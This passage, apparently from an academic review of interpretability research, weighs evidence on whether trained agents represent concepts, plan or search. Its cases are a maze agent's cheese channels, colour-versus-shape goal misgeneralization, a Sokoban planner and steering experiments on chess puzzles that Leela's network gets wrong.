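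Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also prefer tiers of understanding to a yes-or-no answer. They argue that findings about a model's internal workings are evidence about understanding only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. They note that language models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel. Editing one mechanism may therefore show that it uses a concept in the expected way, even though another mechanism produces much of the same behaviour without using that concept.

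### When two concepts always coincide

If two concepts have the same value in every state a researcher has tested, every counterfactual pair that changes one also changes the other. Probes for the two concepts train on the same labels, and their steering vectors are identical. The hypothesis that the agent represents one concept therefore predicts the same results as the hypothesis that it represents the other, and running more interventions built from those states cannot distinguish them.

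"Cheese" and "salient object near the agent" could coincide in this way. The cheese is the only object in the maze besides the mouse, so it is always the most conspicuous thing to approach. If the researcher tests only forks a few squares from the cheese, the cheese is also always near the mouse. The second concept is plausible because Mini and colleagues found that the distance between the cheese and the fork helped predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese. To separate the two concepts, the researcher needs pairs of mazes in which only one of them changes, or in which they refer to different squares.

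| Change to a maze with cheese near the mouse | If the channels represent cheese | If they represent a salient object near the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese far away | They mark its new position | They mark nothing |
| Replace the cheese with a red gem | They mark nothing | They mark the gem |
| Move the cheese far away and put a gem nearby | They mark the cheese | They mark the gem |

The last change is the most useful because each hypothesis predicts activity in a different place. The researcher can then patch the channels' activations into the same maze with neither object present and see where the mouse goes, to test whether the policy uses what the channels mark. The result applies only to those channels, not to the whole agent. For example, they might mark cheese at any distance, while later layers give less weight to cheese that is far away.

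The channels might also mark both objects, or respond to a third property that nobody had considered. The latter happened in a variant of the maze task that Langosco and colleagues devised. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which suggested that it had learned its goal's colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in 5×5 mazes with 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most also strongly preferred the gem. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

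Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives images, as separate grids of red, green and blue values. Yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that finds its goal through the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both, and they think these were the agents that chose the line. To test this, they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. How much an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how much it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which detection through one colour grid does not easily explain.

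So "colour" was a misleading answer to the original question. Many agents seem to have learned something closer to "bright in the green grid", which ordinary language has no word for, and others trained the same way learned something else. The tests measured only behaviour, so they do not show where in the network the detector is.

Philosophers call a related difficulty Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose the cheese channels also respond to a yellow gem. They may represent cheese, in which case the response to the gem is an error, or they may represent "cheese or yellow gem", in which case both responses are correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to explain how a state can have a definite content even though mistakes also produce it. One influential answer is that the content depends on the state's function, which evolution or a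 history of successful use has shaped. Training rewarded the agent for reaching cheese in the maze, so on this answer the response to the gem is an error.

That settles what counts as a mistake, but it does not help predict what the mouse will do when it meets a gem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction between what a concept refers to and how a thinker sorts things with it. Interventions on a network, together with new test cases, provide evidence about how the network sorts things. Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of two properties the network represents if nobody can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

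### Does the Sokoban agent plan?

Bush and colleagues define plans as sequences of potential future actions. By their definition, an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition drops the usual requirement that the agent contain an explicit model of its environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) distinguish plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network causally represents it if a simple probe can extract it and changing the network's state changes the actions as the probe predicts. To search, the network must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value.

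There is good evidence that the agent forms plans and that these influence its behavior. A probe of Taufeeque and colleagues' network predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, the plan they decoded became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. Editing these plans changed the agent's route.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues offer what they describe as qualitative evidence: examples in which the decoded plan first follows a tempting route that won't work and then changes to a longer one that will, or in which the agent reassigns boxes to different targets. A plan could also improve without evaluation if information about a distant wall took several rounds of computation to arrive.

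In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that their network does not perform explicit search, but labelled the finding "low confidence". They could not find a probe for the value of each plan, and saw no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared them. The levels where extra thinking time helped most were also not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. These are null results, and the researchers acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different rule of thumb. The results do not contradict those of Bush and colleagues, since an agent can form and revise a single plan without choosing among several.

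Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) later studied the network's weights and found rival routes for the same box active at the same time, and a mechanism for choosing between them. The table compares this mechanism with the 2024 definition of search.

| Requirement for search | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Generate several plans | It extends alternative routes in parallel, using weights that encode where each move leads |
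| Evaluate their predicted outcomes | It weakens routes that run into obstacles, but its path activations do not represent a route's length |
| Select the plan with the highest value | The strongest activation suppresses its rivals, with a built-in bias between directions |

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q function, which estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state, because the activations determine which route remains. But the agent loses some reward with every step, so a Q function should give a longer route a lower value, and the path activations don't do this.

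The agent plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, and interventions on pruning now support the claim that it evaluates whether routes are feasible. Whether it searches depends on what "value" must include. If ruling out blocked routes and keeping the strongest of the rest is enough, the agent searches. If it must also compare how good the outcomes would be, the evidence is against it comparing routes by length and is incomplete for everything else.

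The same ambiguity affects a bolder claim by Taufeeque and colleagues, that their network is enough to settle whether agents can be mesa-optimizers (trained systems that themselves pursue goals through internal reasoning). They cite its internal planning process and learned value function. The evidence for planning is strong, but calling the path activations a value function is a generous interpretation.

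A more decisive experiment would use two routes that are equally long and equally active at the start, but one would later trap a different box. If the network reliably chose the harmless route, and switched routes when the researcher moved the other box out of danger, it would be evaluating consequences beyond the obstacles on the route.

### Chess solutions that do not reach the board

In the Sokoban experiments, edits to the plan usually changed what the agent did. In chess, a network can apparently compute the right move and then play another. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's policy network on puzzles it solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) studied puzzles the same network gets wrong.

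Sandmann and colleagues read a preferred move from every layer with the logit lens, which switches off everything that later layers would add and passes the activations straight to the network's output stage. These moves make sense and improve with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. On some puzzles, however, a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the full network ranks a different one first. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues except the requirement that Leela choose the right first move. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ends in checkmate.

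Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the single attention entry described earlier again lowered the odds of the correct move. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention stage, so in most of them the ranking changed in the final feed-forward stage, which processes each square separately.

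The rejected solutions are mostly violent. 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they took evaluation terms from Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's king, and calculated how much each layer's policy would change a term c on average:

Σ π(m)·[c(after m) − c(before m)],

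where the sum runs over the legal moves m. Suppose one move raises king safety by 10 points and another lowers it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average of 0, while one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average of 7.5 and thus favours safety more. In Leela, the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves.

The researchers then found the direction in the activations that most increases this average in the final output, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The best edit, at the second-to-last layer, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

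This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the edit recovered solutions the network had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the original success rate of 88.6%, these figures imply gains of about 280 forgotten puzzles and 240 that no layer had solved. Nearly half the gains therefore came from making the network favor riskier moves in positions where no layer had ranked the right move first. This helps on puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices.

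Whether the network "understands but does not act" depends on what it is supposed to have understood. Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that its training called for the safe move, which would have left it nothing to understand. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits. The failure therefore lies in the network rather than in its objective, though such positions probably never came up in training.

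The middle layers may also have ranked the correct move first for a shallow reason, since about three quarters of the solutions are checks or captures, which some earlier layers rank highly anyway. One test used puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one attention entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In those cases, the preference depended on information about the later move. In the others, the information may have travelled by another route, or ranking the move first may not have required it.

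It is also unclear whether the network had judged the line to be winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, its value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it plays. But these values come from two new runs, each with the move already on the board. They show that the network recognises the better position when given it as input, but not that this judgement was available when it chose its move.

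The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the network often computes part of the winning continuation, that this makes the right move more likely, and that later processing outweighs it. On the deflationary view, the network has an ability that it fails to use in these positions. A stricter view would count the failure to use the information in choosing a move as a gap in understanding. On either view, a wrong move is poor evidence that the network lacks the relevant information, and finding a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict the move.

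Two further experiments could show what the steering does. The researcher could pair each puzzle with a nearly identical position in which the same sacrifice fails. If the steered network played the sacrifice in both positions, the edit would only have made it more likely to sacrifice, whereas if it did so only where the sacrifice works, the edit would be letting the network's calculation affect its move. The researcher could also cut the attention entry in layer 12 while steering at layer 13, and count how many of the recovered solutions are lost.
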